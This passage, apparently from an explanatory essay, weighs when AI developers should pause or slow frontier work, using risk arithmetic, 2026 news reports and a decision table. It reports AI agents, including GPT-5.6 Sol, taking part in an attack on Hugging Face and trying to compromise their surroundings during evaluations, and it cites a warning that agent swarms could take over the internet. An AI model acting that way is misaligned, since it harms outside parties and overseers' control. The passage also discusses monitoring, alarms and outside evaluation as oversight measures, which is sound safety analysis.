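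That explains why companies might not wait, but a company that waits alone can still reduce the total risk. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%. If one developer waits for a test and so reduces its own chance to 2%, the total falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%, even if the other changes nothing. Waiting increases the total risk only if it leads the rival to take risks that raise its own chance from 10% to more than about 17%.

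The competition argument is stronger if most of the danger comes from whoever first builds an extremely capable model. Imagine that a careful developer would have a 10% chance of losing control of such a model, or 5% if it took longer, and that a careless rival would have a 30% chance. If q is the probability that waiting lets the rival get there first, the careful developer should wait if

> (1 − q) × 5% + q × 30% < 10%,

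or if q is below 20%. A short pause by a developer with a comfortable lead would probably meet this condition. A year's pause by a developer that is only weeks ahead would not.

Gan cites a rough estimate from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. On that estimate, OpenAI's two-week pause used up at most an eighth of the lead. The gap between American companies may be much smaller, but a company that pauses only some of its training and keeps selling its products still loses little in two weeks.

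The summer of 2026 provided a weak test of the argument. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its slowdown days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue. OpenAI's pause therefore didn't immediately persuade its main rival to follow. But less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably influenced him more than OpenAI's response to it.

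Before the attack, both companies had wanted a joint way to slow AI development. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together, according to Quartz (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes OpenAI's proposal for an international organisation with similar aims. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. Fortune lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

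On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. He said AI capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, *New York Times*). He also warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow.

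The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers of AI. Later that month he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said the country was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way.

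If the lead is as large as Trump believes, a pause of a few weeks would hardly threaten it. His argument is stronger against a long or open-ended slowdown. He could also reply that temporary restrictions tend to last, as the pause on gain-of-function research did. But without government help, American companies have to trust one another's promises, and those promises don't bind Chinese developers.

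ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes that the agreement is harder to put into practice than to reach. One difficulty is verification. A full pause is a cruder measure than a cap on each company's monthly risk of catastrophe, but it is easier to check. In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, an inspector could enforce a pause by checking that no computing power is training or improving models. Enforcing the cap would require measuring the risk itself, which nobody can yet do reliably.

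Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026) that Amodei and Altman agreed to give them the kind of ongoing access an employee has. He welcomes this but doubts that oversight of such powerful systems should depend on voluntary promises. He is surely right as far as the competition argument goes, because a company will worry most about rivals breaking their promises when it is tempted to do the same.

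### Four decisions

Whether to wait depends on what a developer is about to do with the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly sets separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. The table gives a reasonable default for four common decisions.

| Decision | Default while the review is open | Reversible step | Finding that would change course |
|---|---|---|---|
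| First release through the company's own service | Hold back until tests of irreversible dangers are complete | Give selected users access first | Widen access if determined attackers fail to defeat the safeguards, and withdraw it if they succeed |
| Release of open weights | Hold back | Offer the model as a service instead | Publish if the weights would add little to what people can already download |
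| Continued use after an incident | Keep running, without the functions involved | Remove internet access or return to an earlier version | Suspend the service if the fault also appears with customers' safeguards on |
| Internal use or training | Stop the affected work | Resume one task at a time, isolated and monitored | Restart more widely if outsiders confirm that the cause is understood or contained |

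A company doesn't need to finish every test before it first releases a model. If the model might give bad legal advice, the company can watch for complaints and correct it after release. But the company should test safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon before anyone outside has access, because a single success could be a disaster. The 30-day US review fits this approach fairly well, since trusted partners receive the model before the public does.

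A company has much less reason to delay releasing a model if it can switch the model off later. Suppose the company in the example could shut down a flawed model after a tenth of the damage, but would then get no benefit from it. Releasing the model at once would be worth 0.90 × 240 − 0.10 × 100 = 206 units, while a perfect two-month test would yield only 0.90 × 200 = 180, so the company should not wait. If it published the weights, it could not shut the model down. The flaw would again do 1,000 units of damage, and releasing at once would be worth only 140, so the perfect test would justify the delay.

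That is why a model can be ready for release as a service months before its weights are ready to publish. In those months, the developer can see how people use it. But people who download the weights can also remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it, so the developer should test a version without safeguards too. The developer shouldn't wait indefinitely, because once others have published models of similar ability, holding one more back prevents little harm and denies researchers and small companies the chance to study and adapt it.

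After an incident, a company should distinguish the model from the circumstances in which it failed. OpenAI kept selling its products in July, although people outside the company were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany it in ChatGPT.

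In the earlier example of a system already in use, the benefit was 20 units a month, and a flaw would cause 100 units of harm. If safeguards reduced that harm to 1 unit, keeping the system running would be worthwhile even if it were certainly flawed. OpenAI's decision therefore looks reasonable in retrospect. But that figure comes from a single evaluation by the company itself, which published it on 26 August, five weeks after discovering what its agents had done. In July, it would have been more careful to keep the chatbot available but limit what the company's agents could do on the internet until it had the result.

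Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating the current one. A pause in training removes only the first, so it would not have protected those customers. A company that announces a pause should therefore say whether it has stopped training, internal use or the public service.

Internal use needs the most cautious default, because outsiders can't see it and the models often run without the safeguards customers get. OpenAI has adopted a good rule for part of it. If its monitoring raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Staff are now expected to stop when they are uncertain, whereas in early July the evaluations went ahead despite uncertainty. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.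 That is substantial, but it lets research continue while nothing is wrong.

A company can also keep its newest model away from its most sensitive work. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. This would slow the development of stronger models and give staff time to discover faults in a model before it helps to build the next one. But it would put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals did not do the same, so it depends on coordination much more than a short pause does.

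OpenAI has not yet given outsiders a say in when to restart a stopped run. Its new procedures specify who inside the company may stop a run or approve a restart, which is an improvement on July. Those people may still be under pressure to resume, since every week of delay is costly. For a serious incident, the company could ask an outside evaluator to confirm the fix and interview each team about earlier warning signs. This might have added a few days to the July stoppage, and the evaluator would have had a good chance of learning what one team had seen in May.
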